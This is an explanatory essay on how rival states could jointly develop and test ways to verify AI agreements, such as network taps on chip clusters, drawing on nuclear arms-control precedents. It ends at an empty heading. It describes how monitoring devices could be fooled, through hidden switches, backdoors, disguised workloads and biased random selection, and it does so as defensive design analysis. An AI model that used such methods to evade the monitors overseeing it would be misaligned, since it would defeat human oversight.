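# Where rival states could do joint research on verifying AI agreements

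## Joint verification research and what it needs from a host

Joint verification research is work by scientists from rival states on ways to check that each state keeps to an agreement. A well-known example from nuclear arms control is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The same idea has now come up for artificial intelligence (AI). States that distrust each other may still want limits on AI, such as a cap on the size of models that anyone may train or safety tests that a model must pass before wide release. Each state would want to check that the other observes the limits, but the devices for doing so hardly exist yet. The host is the institution that houses, staffs or convenes the research to develop them, and both states have to trust the results.

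Verification means checking that another party keeps to an agreed rule, with enough confidence to act on the result, though not with certainty. The state that checks is the inspecting side and the state that opens itself to checking is the inspected side; under a mutual agreement, each is both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as anything that raises one party's confidence in the other's compliance, usually by catching violations. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains the need for verification with the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from restraint but neither dares to hold back alone. If each can see what the other does, a deal becomes possible. The report's historical example is the late Cold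 War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

People use the word "verification" for three different jobs. Researching methods means finding out whether a given check works and how a cheat would get round it. Running inspections means using the finished check repeatedly in real data centres, under rules that both governments have signed. Judging compliance means deciding whether an odd reading amounts to a breach, which is partly a political decision. For example, instruments cannot settle how to interpret a state's refusal to let inspectors see one hall of a data centre. A treaty may count the refusal as a violation in itself, or the other side may presume that it hides one.

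An inspectorate needs a treaty that gives it a right of entry, but a research team can work without one because it uses its own equipment and is free to break it. Finding a place where rival states could work together on methods is therefore easier, since it involves only research. A laboratory that no government would accept as a judge of its conduct might still be a good place to test whether a sensor can be fooled.

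### What remains to be invented

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, describes the problem in detail, drawing on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. It covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of AI chips running for several months. At this scale, a state must establish four things about its rival: whether the rival produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims; whether those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties the rules require; whether the declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did; and whether there are undeclared data centres.

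Baker and colleagues propose verifying AI agreements through six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call "layers", so that a flaw in one does not undermine the others. For some layers, they also list the research still needed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main drawback | Open research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; one side may not trust the chip's suppliers | Check a scanned chip against its design files; verify a workload even if its author disguises it; develop open, well-vetted security hardware and get it into leading chips |
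| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared use | Technical, logistical and security problems; the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip | Design and make the taps; show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work; build trusted clusters |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total chip use, while secured chips re-run part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs trusted clusters too | Detect code and data that someone has designed to fool partial re-runs; predict a workload's power signature; make the sensors and tamper-proof enclosures |
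| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a narrow, non-public channel | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay | None on the list |
| Interviews with personnel | Interviewers look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie | None on the list |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | More adversarial; third parties can hardly check the findings | None on the list |

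A trusted cluster, which appears twice in the table, is a small set of computers that both sides physically secure and use to analyse confidential records. The lower half of the table has blanks partly because Baker and colleagues filtered their list and did unclassified research, and much information about spying is secret. Even so, the open problems they name are mostly in engineering and computer science, where a laboratory can host the work. They also name three general needs: money, pilot programmes, and "red teaming", in which skilled attackers try to defeat a proposed method before anyone relies on it.

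Baker and colleagues say they could outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but also that determined states could probably circumvent the chip-based and device-based layers until the research makes substantial progress. The second statement should weigh more with a government deciding whether to sign an agreement, because outlining an answer is much easier than making it work, and their paper had not gone through formal peer review. They also deliberately leave aside the question of whether a limit on training computation would make anyone safer, which a state might not know even if it could perfectly verify that a model stayed below the limit.

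Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful about verification, even under four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to spread the training of large models over many small data centres, that algorithms will improve so fast that a given amount of computing yields far more capability, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that future treaties may have to cover even those uses. On these assumptions, agreements to pool resources can be verified today, and rules about computations in data centres could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe combines special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can analyse records without exposing them. But detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI, especially weapons,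 face political and technical obstacles that five years of work would only partly remove. They also find that research and policy work done now would lower the cost of later agreements and ease the security worries those agreements raise.

Scher and Thiergart sound more cautious about the same technology. The vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of research first. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the things that states must start on early. They also point out that access can often substitute for technology. An inspector who may walk into a data centre and count the chips does not need a device to do it. States without good devices would have to accept far more intrusion or go without the agreement, so the purpose of the research is to make verification less intrusive.

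All these timescales are expert guesses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, observed in 2026 that most of the promising verification technologies had not yet become working prototypes, so there is little experience with which to correct the guesses. IFP also estimated that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, "by some optimistic measures". That figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude, but even so it is striking when compared with the right-hand column of the table.

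Demand for the work has grown faster than the workforce. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They claimed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that governments should have the option of pacing it. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for doing so. IFP found some empirical support for the first claim, thought the other two were harder to measure, and noted that the request was loose enough to fit many policies. It concluded that without better verification technology, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would probably have to rely on mass inspections or shut down data centres, and "pacing" might in practice mean a pause.

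### Who should do the developing

One answer is that the rivals should develop the methods jointly from the start. Few people have defended this position at length, so the case for it has to be pieced together. The letter comes near it in calling for an "international effort", but doesn't specify whether American and Chinese engineers would work together. A better argument is that joint design would make the devices easier for both sides to vet. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, both sides must vet a network tap, and both must be able to secure the trusted cluster. A state that receives a finished device from its rival has to work out why the designers made each choice, and it will suspect every choice it cannot explain. It would have much less to work out if its own engineers had taken part in the design. Specialists are also very scarce, and two separate programmes would use them up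 on much the same work. But cooperation carries risks, because technology may leak and people who learn how a check detects cheating also learn how to cheat. Joint work also cannot begin until both governments permit it.

IFP would rather the United States develop verification technology at home while talking to China. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium of government, industry and philanthropy. Chip designers and AI companies have expertise that the US government lacks, and they can start without China's consent. The work would be useful even if no treaty followed, because companies could use the same tools to verify promises to one another. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set a precedent with Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Under IFP's plan, the two governments would begin discussing which technologies they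 would use and in what settings, so that each could adjust its own programme accordingly. IFP also wants the international network of national AI institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI, to work with China's counterpart on harmonising verification techniques.

If the two states develop taps separately and compare designs only once each has a finished device, each will have worked for years on its own idea of what a tap should do. They may then spend more years arguing over whose device to take apart. Early discussion of the kind IFP recommends reduces this risk, but only if the talks cover specifications.

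The remaining position is to rely on each state's own intelligence services, which needs no cooperation or new invention and already works in part. IFP argues for strengthening this capacity whatever else happens, because devices in declared data centres prove little if the other side has large undeclared ones, and because governments may want a deal before the devices are ready. Satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales could all help to find hidden computing. But intelligence is much better at locating a data centre than at revealing what ran inside it. Harack and colleagues judge unilateral methods to be "of limited use" for computations, because a state cannot reliably observe the details of another state's computing. A government that accuses its rival based on a secret source can also seldom let third parties examine that source.

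Intelligence can address the question about undeclared data centres, but it leaves most of the other three unanswered. The two sides can combine joint and national development, since a project has several stages and they need not do all of them in the same room. Following one device from beginning to end helps show which stages they must share.

### The tap project

Suppose two rival states decide to design, build and attack a network tap that both would accept. We will call this the tap project.

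Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which divide the work and keep exchanging intermediate results. A tap is useful because this traffic carries traces of what the chips are computing. The inspected side declares what a cluster of chips did over some period, and the tap records the cluster's traffic. In Baker and colleagues' version, the traffic includes the "kernels", the small programs that the chips execute. The record goes to a trusted cluster, where software compares it with the declaration. The trusted cluster releases only an agreed answer, ideally just whether the two match. If the software finds traffic that the declared work cannot explain, the inspected side has to account for it.

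The project begins with the two sides writing a specification that states which violations the tap must detect, how often it may miss one or raise a false alarm, and what it must never disclose. The inspecting side will want the tap to record far more than the inspected side will, and they will return to the compromise they reach here in every later argument.

In the design stage, engineers turn the specification into circuits, internal software and a method of analysis. They must choose early between kinds of tap that could be fitted to chips already in use, which saves money and time, and the strongest versions, which need redesigned hardware around the chip. Analysing the traffic may prove harder than building the tap, because a cheat can disguise a forbidden computation as a permitted one. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of showing, from traffic alone, that a cluster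 ran *only* the declared work.

Even if the design contains nothing hidden, a factory that one side controls could add a secret circuit during manufacturing. The two sides therefore need a way to confirm that the finished device matches its design, for instance by scanning samples and comparing their layout with the design files. Baker and colleagues list that comparison among the open tasks for AI chips, and a tap raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

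Attack testing comes next. One team plays a state that wants to cheat, and tries to train a forbidden model without the tap reporting anything unusual. Another plays an inspecting side that wants to steal, and tries to extract model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or other secrets from the tap. IFP has suggested a similar contest, with mock agreements between teams and prizes for breaking them undetected. The engineers then revise the design, and sometimes the specification, in response to what either team finds. This cycle of testing and revision would probably take most of the time.

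The last stage is acceptance, which each government has to reach for its own reasons. When it is the inspecting side, it needs authentication, which is assurance that the device reports accurately and that nobody has altered it. When it is the inspected side, it needs certification, which is assurance that the device is safe and reveals nothing beyond what both sides agreed. A tap needs both, because otherwise the inspecting side will ignore its readings or the inspected side will refuse to plug it in.

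Each state can build components, write candidate software and train its own attackers at home without telling the other anything. The specification needs both states by definition. Attack testing also needs both, at least at the end, because a state will have little faith in a report that its rival's experts tried hard to break the rival's own device and failed. Each government decides on acceptance alone, but its experts can only advise it on what they have examined themselves. The case for a shared host is strongest for these three stages.

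### Three tests for a host

A host that meant to carry the tap project to acceptance would have to pass three tests.

The first requirement is credibility, which matters as early as the specification. Both states must believe the host's results, including the unwelcome ones. If one government pays for the laboratory, appoints its director and can deny visas to the other's engineers, the other government will give little weight to a finding that "the tap resists all known attacks". Even at a prestigious host, each side's own experts need to be able to take part on equal terms, repeat the measurements, and publish or report home when they disagree.

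A host also has to protect secrets from the other participants as well as from outsiders. If it can't keep anything confidential, it will get only toy problems to work on. Chip designs and model weights belong to companies that a leak would hurt, and the attackers bring methods that their governments may use elsewhere. The project also creates secrets of its own, since a list of the tap's remaining weaknesses would show how to cheat on the future agreement.

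Joint research also needs a testbed of AI hardware that researchers may open, alter and break. Engineers cannot learn from simulation alone how a tap behaves on a busy link between thousands of real chips, or whether a hostile operator can keep data from reaching it. IFP calls access to advanced AI hardware a major bottleneck for prototyping even inside the United States. Access would be harder still for a joint project, because engineers from both countries would need to handle the hardware and Washington restricts which chips China may have.

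Satisfying one test can make another harder to pass. Openness to visiting scientists makes a host more credible but harder to secure, and the newest chips tend to come with legal conditions on who may work with them. A host might therefore suit one stage of the tap project and not the next. For example, a site with only a quiet conference room could host the writing of a specification, but not attacks on a rack of servers.

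### Where the official talks stand

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to talk about AI, and have held some talks. The opening came at the Beijing summit in May. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking". Bessent wanted a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and said Washington could hold the talks because it was ahead. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials say such talks also give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, but China can reason the same way, and a joint laboratory would give both sides more to look at than a meeting does. This is one reason the security test comes up so early.

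When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a standing dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for Caixin, Gilad Abiri described the dialogue as an exchange on AI's risks and benefits. He wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system.

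Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents. His reported remarks do not mention joint research. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

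Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI, according to Bessent on CNBC the next day, was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is the fullest report. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is an awkward starting point for verification because military uses of AI are close to the category that Harack and colleagues rate as hardest to verify, and the announcement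 did not cover rules for data centres, where research could achieve most.

The official dialogue is separate from the summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese daily UDN, described a first round in the United States in September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and gave 27 November as the date of the next. No account of that round's outcome seems to be public.

The announced terms of these meetings do not include joint research on verification. The nearest item is the exchange of testing practices, which could in principle expand to include verification methods, and IFP has urged Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Meanwhile, hardware policy has moved away from cooperation. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to make it harder for Chinese users to rent computing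 power on advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Beijing's objections to the controls alongside Xi's call for the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

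## How both sides come to trust the same equipment

Even if the official dialogue one day took up joint research, and a reputable institute tested a network tap and found it sound, neither government would yet have much reason to install such taps. The institute would have tested particular units on particular days. The data centre would use different units, which would have come off a production line, crossed a border, waited in a storeroom and perhaps received new software. The institute's reputation is evidence about its staff, but it is little evidence about what happened to those units before they were installed.

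Reputable testers can still look for the wrong thing. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner (2020) drew on their work assessing vulnerabilities at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In both ordinary security devices and international nuclear safeguards, which highly reputable institutions run, they frequently found "security theater", meaning measures that look secure but hardly hinder a real adversary. Each side therefore has to base its confidence on what it can do to the equipment itself.

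### Who touches the device last

The inspecting side wants authentication, which *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* breaks into three assurances: that the builders followed the design, that the equipment works as the design intends, and that it has no hidden features that would let a false declaration pass. The inspected side wants certification that the equipment is safe and won't reveal that side's secrets. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) presented this distinction to a joint meeting of American and Chinese arms-control scientists in Beijing.

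Either assurance is fairly easy to get alone. The side that needs it (the inspecting side for authentication, the inspected side for certification) would build the tap at home, carry it to the data centre and let nobody else near it. When both assurances are needed, each side worries that the other altered the device if the other handled it last. Suppose that on the morning of installation the inspected side opens the tap to look for a hidden transmitter and finds none. The inspecting side can no longer be sure what went into the box while it was open, so it asks to open the tap again, and then the inspected side has the same worry. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, expected both sides to insist on the last private inspection of a nuclear detector. The dispute gets worse once a tap has recorded real traffic,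 because the box may now contain secrets and the inspected side won't let anyone else open it at all.

The two sides disagree much less about engineering. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, took a list of design principles for such instruments and crossed out those that only one side needed, two for each side. The rest, such as simple circuits, separate modules, minimal functions and complete documentation, served both. Each side also wants to ban "black boxes", components that only the other side fully understands. But the analysis assumes that both governments are committed to the agreement, and a rival's commitment might fade within two years of signing.

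The two sides disagree about how much the instrument should show. The usual compromise in nuclear work is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in a secret measurement and releases only an agreed answer, typically a red or green light. The trusted cluster would do the same job in the tap project. But the better the barrier protects the inspected side's secrets, the less information the inspecting side has for checking the instrument. A physicist can examine a full radiation spectrum for signs of forgery, but a green light looks the same whether the measurement was good or someone rigged the light.

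### The remedies and their gaps

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure to get around the problem of the last look. In the tap project, engineers from both sides would first design the tap together, and a factory would make a batch of identical taps. The inspected side would examine the whole batch in private until it was satisfied. The inspecting side would then pick at random which taps to install in the data centre and which to take home, and the two sides would lock the spares away under joint seal. The two sides would test the taps chosen for the data centre together on site and switch them on. The inspected side would be the last to examine these taps in private, but the inspecting side could examine the identical ones at home without limit, even sawing them in half.

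Writing the specification together prevents misunderstandings and exposes any feature that one side would later refuse. However, the specification can't show whether a factory has followed it, and writing it together gives a rival the chance to put a weakness into the design. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in jointly developed infrastructure as one risk of working with a rival. The paper still rates verification research among the areas that may suit cooperation particularly well.

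Open designs are a partial defence, because each side's own experts can read every drawing and every line of code. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, makes access to all source code a basic principle. But experts can find only weaknesses they recognise, and reading won't reveal differences between the drawings and the finished equipment, or faults that the compiler adds when it turns source code into machine code.

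Duplicate units give the two sides copies they can compare and destroy, but comparison misses anything all the copies share. Random selection stops a cheat from sending altered copies to the data centre and unaltered ones to the rival's laboratory. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* against treating it as a panacea, because it detects nothing by itself and only moves the examination to a place where the inspecting side has time and good equipment. The inspecting side must also know that nobody has touched either the installed unit or its twin since the selection, which is hard when the installed unit is in a rival's building far from the border.

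A random draw can be biased even when nobody cheats. *On Improving the Uniformity of Randomness with Alameda County's Random Selection Process* (Hall, 2008) examined how a Californian county used numbered ping-pong balls to choose election precincts for a hand recount. Under this procedure, 409 precincts, about a third of the total, were half as likely to be chosen as the others. If a draw of taps had a similar bias, a state that knew of it could give its altered units the numbers less likely to be drawn.

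After the draw, the two sides rely on seals and joint custody, meaning that neither side is ever alone with the equipment. A good seal shows whether someone has opened a box since it was sealed, but not whether someone tampered with the contents earlier. A seal that an expert can open and close without trace is worse than none, because people rely on it. The tap's recordings need protection too, because even a perfect tap would be useless if someone could swap them on the way to the trusted cluster. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) extends authentication to the data, which must come from the right equipment and period and remain unaltered afterwards.

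Dismantling a unit and comparing it with a trusted copy reveals any physical changes the examiners can see, but the unit can't be used afterwards. Testing a working unit leaves it intact but misses what Tolk called a "hidden switch" in a 2007 talk, a feature that makes equipment behave correctly during tests and wrongly in use. A tap is more vulnerable to this trick than a plutonium detector, because the inspected side supplies the traffic that the tap reads. A secret pattern in that traffic could trigger the switch. A 64-bit pattern would have about 18 billion billion possible values, and testers trying a billion a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

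Independent attack teams look for vulnerabilities the designers missed. Tolk wants every party to an agreement to carry out its own vulnerability assessment. However, a team that finds a way to blind the tap may report that its attacks failed, because its own government could exploit the flaw. Mixed teams, in which each side's attackers watch the other's work, make such flaws harder to hide.

### How many taps to dismantle

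The value of random selection depends on the numbers. Suppose the factory delivers 40 taps and the inspected side has secretly altered 4 of them. The inspecting side draws *k* taps at random and dismantles them. There are C(40,*k*) ways to draw *k* taps from 40, and C(36,*k*) of these contain only sound taps. The chance of missing all four altered taps is therefore

C(36,*k*) / C(40,*k*).

For *k* = 10, this equals (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%. For *k* = 20, it falls to about 5%, but that scraps half the batch, and spare units cost money.

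These figures assume that the examiners recognise every altered tap they open. If they recognise each one only half the time, the chance of missing everything at *k* = 10 rises to about 58%. That figure assumes that each examination succeeds or fails independently of the others. But the examiners may have a single method, such as a certain kind of scan, that either reveals this type of alteration or doesn't. If the method has a 50% chance of working, the chance of missing everything can never fall below 50%, however many taps they open.

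| Taps dismantled | Examiners recognise every altered tap | They recognise each one half the time, independently | Their one method has an even chance of working at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 77% | 79% |
| 10 | 30% | 58% | 65% |
| 20 | 5% | 31% | 53% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 15% | 50% |

The chance of exposure also depends on how many taps are altered. A cheat who altered only one of the 40 would escape a perfect examination of ten taps 75% of the time. But one tap might cover only a small part of the cluster, and if the inspecting side also draws lots to decide where each tap goes, the cheat can't choose which part. A 70% chance of exposure may be enough to deter a government that would lose a valuable agreement if caught, but that depends on what the government stands to gain from cheating, which the calculation doesn't include.

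### When nobody can see the alteration

For chips, the last column of the table is probably the most realistic. A modern chip contains billions of transistors in many thin layers, and examiners have to grind it down and photograph each layer before they can try to compare it with the design files. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open task. If the microscope can't reveal an extra circuit in one chip, opening more taps with the same circuit will add almost nothing to the chance of finding it, and the money should go into better examination.

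The taps' small size is only of limited help in checking them. In their paper on random selection, MacArthur and colleagues argue that complexity matters less once a component is small enough for the inspecting side to take home, because with enough time and access that side can reverse-engineer it completely. This is plausible for the neutron counters and simple electronics they had in mind, but much less plausible for a fast modern processor, which a tap may need to keep up with the traffic between AI chips.

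An alteration in the design itself is worse, because every unit carries it and comparing samples with each other won't reveal it. Comparison helps only if the inspecting side has a "golden copy" from a source that the cheat couldn't reach. One way to get one is what Tolk calls a blind buy, in which buyers purchase parts anonymously on the open market so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to doctor. If possible, they buy enough from one production lot to last the whole agreement. Tolk wants them to buy compilers the same way. Blind buying works for parts sold by the thousand, but less well for a special part from a single manufacturer that knows all its customers.

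Software is somewhat easier to check. A cryptographic test can confirm that the program in a device matches a trusted copy, often without anyone opening the case. The test proves only that the two are identical, so someone still has to check the trusted copy itself. As another defence, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* presents a barrier design in which the hardware and firmware come from different suppliers, which should make it harder for one supplier to corrupt the whole device. The two suppliers could still collude, and the arrangement would offer little protection if one government controlled both.

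These considerations favour building the tap from old, simple, widely available chips. It would be bulkier and slower than a modern one, and keeping up with one cluster might take many units, but examiners could come much closer to understanding it completely.

### Britain and Norway build an information barrier

Two nuclear projects each produced a jointly developed, working instrument. The United Kingdom and Norway began theirs in 2007. The two governments write in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had never before tried to collaborate in this field. They report in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) that the non-governmental group VERTIC also took part.

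The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping Norway towards a nuclear weapon, so the partners could not discuss warhead design. They began with cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for plutonium, which the UK government said would let the participants discuss every technical problem freely. The tap project could similarly start with the traffic of small public models, which nobody needs to protect.

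The instrument was a light, battery-powered box that the team built from standard commercial parts. It measured gamma rays to test whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample exceeded an agreed threshold, and gave a pass or fail result. The team wrote two versions of the software to find out which was easier to authenticate. One was in a high-level language that needs a compiler, and the other was in assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions. In 2012 the partners tried the box at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams, with European inspectors present. They then improved the accuracy of the analysis and tested it again in 2014 against internationally recognised standard samples.

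The barrier worked in the laboratory, but an exercise in December 2010 showed how much harder inspection is at a real site. At Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, British staff played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and Norwegians played the inspectors. The British side withheld the building plans for security reasons, so the inspectors couldn't tell which routes someone might use to divert material. It also refused to discuss how the weapon containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals would hold or whether Torland could fool the detector. They left without a workable inspection strategy. The same difficulty would arise with a tap in a data centre, because an inspector who doesn't know the cabling can't tell whether traffic can bypass the tap.

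Norway and the United Kingdom call their barrier a research tool and say that operational use would be difficult for several reasons. They hadn't settled how to interpret a green light when nobody may reveal what the object is really made of. Delegates at a 2011 workshop also raised the "initialization problem" of how to know that the object entering verification is the one the inspected side says it is. We can learn little about sabotage from the project, since Britain and Norway are military allies and neither had much reason to plant a hidden switch in the other's software.

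### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States and Russia were a much harder case. In 1996 they and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes worldwide, launched the Trilateral Initiative. According to the IAEA (2001), it aimed to create a new system for verifying nuclear material released from the two states' defence programmes. Inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container held weapon plutonium without learning secrets about the weapon it came from.

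*Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, counts the verification method the partners found among the initiative's main results. An instrument behind an information barrier would check whether an object contained plutonium, how much, and in what isotopic composition. Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) noted that none of the parties had yet made a legal commitment, and the initiative ended in 2002. Rockwood and Shea, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think the initiative's model agreement could still serve as the basis for new agreements.

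American and Russian laboratories continued with the instrument, AVNG. They wrote its specifications together, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear institute in Sarov, designed and built it. In June 2009 the Russians demonstrated it there to American observers over three days. The machine and the plutonium were in a secure area, so the observers sat in a conference room in an open one. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes how the observers followed events by telephone in the morning and watched a full video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, the observers handed over objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's recording. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave, and chose which plutonium source came next.

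The instrument had one light for the presence of plutonium, one for a mass above 2 kg and one for a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. It showed the correct lights in every assay, including one of a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It also shut down properly when the operators opened a door during a secret measurement, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop. However, the reported runs used only sources far from both thresholds. They didn't include a 2 kg source with a ratio of 0.10 that the Russians had also made, which would have been the hardest test of accuracy because it was at both thresholds.

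AVNG had an open mode, which displayed full data for unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. The obvious way to cheat was to build in a hidden switch that made the machine measure correctly in open mode and give false results in secure mode. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe the defence in *AVNG Authentication Features*. One computer made the measurement and a second controlled the mode, and data could pass only from the first to the second, so the measuring computer could not detect which mode it was in. On the last day, the operators measured a source in open mode, filled in the groove that marked its container as unclassified, and measured it again in secure mode.

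This defence works only if the machine in Sarov matched the drawings. The Americans knew the drawings well, but they had no identical machine to take home and cut open. Thron and colleagues mention random selection of the electronic modules only as something the design would allow, and they say that authenticating such a system generally can't give absolute confidence. In their 2012 paper, MacArthur and colleagues say that the project explored some of the issues of joint development without being "a true joint development", and that the practicalities of random selection were "not well understood". They wrote this after years of effort, and research has continued since. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (2018), Benz and Tolk estimate that this research is about 30 years old.

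The other difficulty was the project's slow pace. The partners had presented general requirements by 2001 but didn't see the complete machine work until 2009. Luke (2010), writing from the American side in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, thought this was much too long and blamed some of the delay on staff turnover, though budgets and politics also played a part. The experts had at first met twice a year, with monthly calls in between, and he thought they should have talked even more. Such a delay would matter more for a tap project, because the hardware in an AI data centre would change several times in eight years, while plutonium stays the same. By the time the device was ready, the chips it was designed for would no longer be in use.

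Luke concluded that adversaries can design an instrument together, but only with a great deal of work. He also believed that each state should do much more on its own before the next joint design, and that joint work should wait until the parties had defined what they wanted to verify. Norway and the United Kingdom likewise found that generic devices may be hard to use under a particular treaty. Both findings support IFP's plan for parallel national programmes, at least for components. They also strengthen the case for agreeing on the specification early.

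### What the procedures ask of a host

For access to be equal, each side needs the same number of badges, a room where it can examine units without the other watching, and the right to take units home and destroy them. If local law or the host's rules let only one side do these things, the random draw protects only that side.

The two sides have to share custody of the equipment, because the host's own staff could tamper with it. A guard with a key to the storeroom, or a technician who updates software at night, can undo months of careful selection. Each side therefore needs its own lock on the storeroom and should keep its own record of every opening.

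Researchers must be free to publish failures or report them home, as they are with other results. If a funder can conceal that an attack team opened a seal in ten minutes, every favourable report from that laboratory loses value, because readers can't tell whether the equipment passed or someone suppressed a failure. This rule must be in place before the first test, since afterwards one side will usually have a reason to oppose it.

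## Keeping secrets in a shared laboratory

The engineers on the tap project have to report home, so a host should assume that a visiting engineer's government will learn whatever the engineer sees. The host can control what the engineer sees, but the laws of the two countries determine whether the engineer may enter.

### Four risks of working with a rival

In their April 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of joint research on AI safety. Joint work may advance the most capable AI everywhere, which a state will dislike if it hoped to keep those capabilities to itself. It may help a lagging rival catch up. It may expose secrets about other strategic technology, for example when researchers estimating the danger of AI cyberattacks need to know how a country's digital infrastructure works. It may also let a rival do deliberate harm by misusing shared resources or planting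 a backdoor.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research less risky than shared infrastructure or model evaluation. Verification mostly confirms or refutes an existing claim about a system. Showing that a training run used the declared amount of computing doesn't require a better model or reveal how to build one. The two sides can also limit in advance what a check reveals. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory using certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed state may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

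Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. Chips bought for safety experiments can also be used to train a harmful model, and building a joint system on top of national ones may reveal how the national ones work. In evaluation, researchers try to draw out a model's full capabilities, and their techniques can make the model more capable in ordinary use. A joint test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may also require sensitive knowledge of such attacks and privileged access to the model.

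Bucknall and colleagues don't claim their ranking is definitive, and they name exceptions. Designing a hardware check may require deep knowledge of existing chips, and inspectors in a data centre could note its machines and their vulnerabilities. The ranking is also hard to apply because a real project seldom fits in one category. The purpose of the tap project is verification research, but its testbed and trusted cluster are shared infrastructure, and its attack tests resemble evaluations of a dangerous skill.

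### What the tap project would give away

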